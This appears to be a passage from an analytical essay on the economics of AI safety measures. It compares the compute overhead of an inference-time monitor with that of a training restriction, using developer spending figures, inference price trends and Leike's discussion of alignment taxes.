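Measuring the monitor against the weakened model without a monitor, which gives 1.24, avoids double counting. So does measuring the whole package against the original model and converting only once. Adding a capability loss to a rise in lifetime compute is also double counting, because a developer either uses more compute to keep the answers as good as before or accepts worse answers.

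### How much compute goes to inference

Developers rarely publish f, and most of the available evidence is in dollars. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's filing for its planned stock-market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which at most $2.38 billion (27%) was for serving customers. Free access accounted for at most another $0.64 billion, which would bring the share to 34%. A year earlier, serving customers accounted for up to 44% of a much smaller bill.

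Estimates for other companies vary more. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, using press reports in Anthropic's case. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which appears to use the same data, gives these amounts:

| Developer | R&D compute | Inference compute | f in dollars (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 0.40 |
| Minimax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | 0.22 |
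| Z.ai | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.05 |

Every figure except Anthropic's for 2025 is below 0.385, which favours the monitor over the training restriction. Anthropic's figures of 0.27 to 0.40 would also imply, by the rule for the best split, an s between 1.5 and 2.7, close to the measured rates for longer reasoning. But company accounts aren't a good guide to the life of a single model, for at least two reasons.

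One is growth in compute spending, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports is fourfold each year at Anthropic. If the company trained today's models half a year ago, its budget was about half as large then, so comparing this year's serving with this year's training understates f. Doubling the ratio of inference to training raises f from 0.27 to 0.43, past the point where A becomes cheaper.

The other is that "R&D" covers much more than training the final model. According to the title of a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. The rest includes experiments and, in Anthropic's accounts, the company's own use of Claude, which is inference. If final runs took 30% of Anthropic's R&D compute (a made-up figure) and we counted only final runs and serving, f for the first half of 2026 would be 0.63 with free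 access included.

It's safer to ask which part of the bill each measure affects. Measure B, the monitor, would have added 24% to about $3 billion of serving costs, or $0.72 billion. Measure A, the training restriction, would have added 15% to whatever spending it applied to. That would have been $0.89 billion if it applied to all $5.93 billion of training, research and internal use, or $0.27 billion if it applied only to final runs, using the made-up 30% share. The monitor is cheaper only if the training restriction affects more than about 81% of that $5.93 billion, and most training restrictions probably wouldn't.

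Shares of dollars may also differ from shares of FLOP. Inference depends more than training on how fast chips can move data, so a dollar may buy fewer operations in inference. Inference's share of dollars would then overstate f in FLOP. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

### Bills, prices and scarce compute

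Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only by a factor of about 3. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a rapid fall in the price of a given benchmark score. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do especially well on benchmarks, so the price may fall more slowly for ordinary work.

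Cheaper inference makes a safety check cheaper but doesn't by itself reduce k. If a query costs $1 and its check costs 24 cents, an 80% fall in prices brings them to 20 cents and 4.8 cents, and k is still 1.24. The developer saves money, and so does a competitor that doesn't run the check.

Making a model more efficient can even raise k. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens and a fixed-length check uses as much compute as 240 of them. If a better model needs only 200 tokens for the same answer and the check is unchanged, k rises from 1.24 to 2.2. To lower k, developers have to reduce the check's compute relative to the model's, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

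The total cost need not fall either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now use more compute partly because people give them larger tasks. If the overhead grows in proportion to the task, larger tasks leave k unchanged but raise f, which increases the total cost of any constraint on inference.

Supply also matters. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power as a whole. But demand may be growing faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that if trends continued, a shortage was probably near and would raise the price of the most capable models. Anthropic's customers already want more compute than it has, according to its updated filing, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion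 in Q3* (2026). The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and blamed an operating loss mainly on expensive short-term capacity.

When a developer can't buy more compute, the overhead costs it more than the price of the extra compute. If the number of chips for serving is fixed, a 24% overhead means they can do 19% less customer work. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, so losing 19% of its sales would have cost about $3.2 billion, over four times the $0.72 billion for the extra compute. The $3.2 billion is an upper limit, because the company could raise prices, drop its least valuable traffic or take chips from research.

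### Overheads on a small part of the work

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considers AI systems that do the alignment work for the next generation of models. If that work would normally take compute worth 1% of the new model's development cost, a tax of 1,000% (k = 11) raises the share to 11%. The combined cost of development and alignment work then rises by only 10%, whereas the same tax on everything would multiply the combined cost by 11.

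Leike's condition is that the tax on the next generation must not be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes will compound. If the taxed cost doubled as a percentage of development cost with each generation, it would rise from 11% to 88% in three generations.

He also considers a case in which alignment research needs to succeed only once, by finding a method that works for models of any ability. There is then no series of models over which to spread the cost, and the percentage matters much less than whether humanity could raise enough money in time to pay for the whole search, tax included. Leike thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable, unless the untaxed cost is already close to the most humanity could raise.
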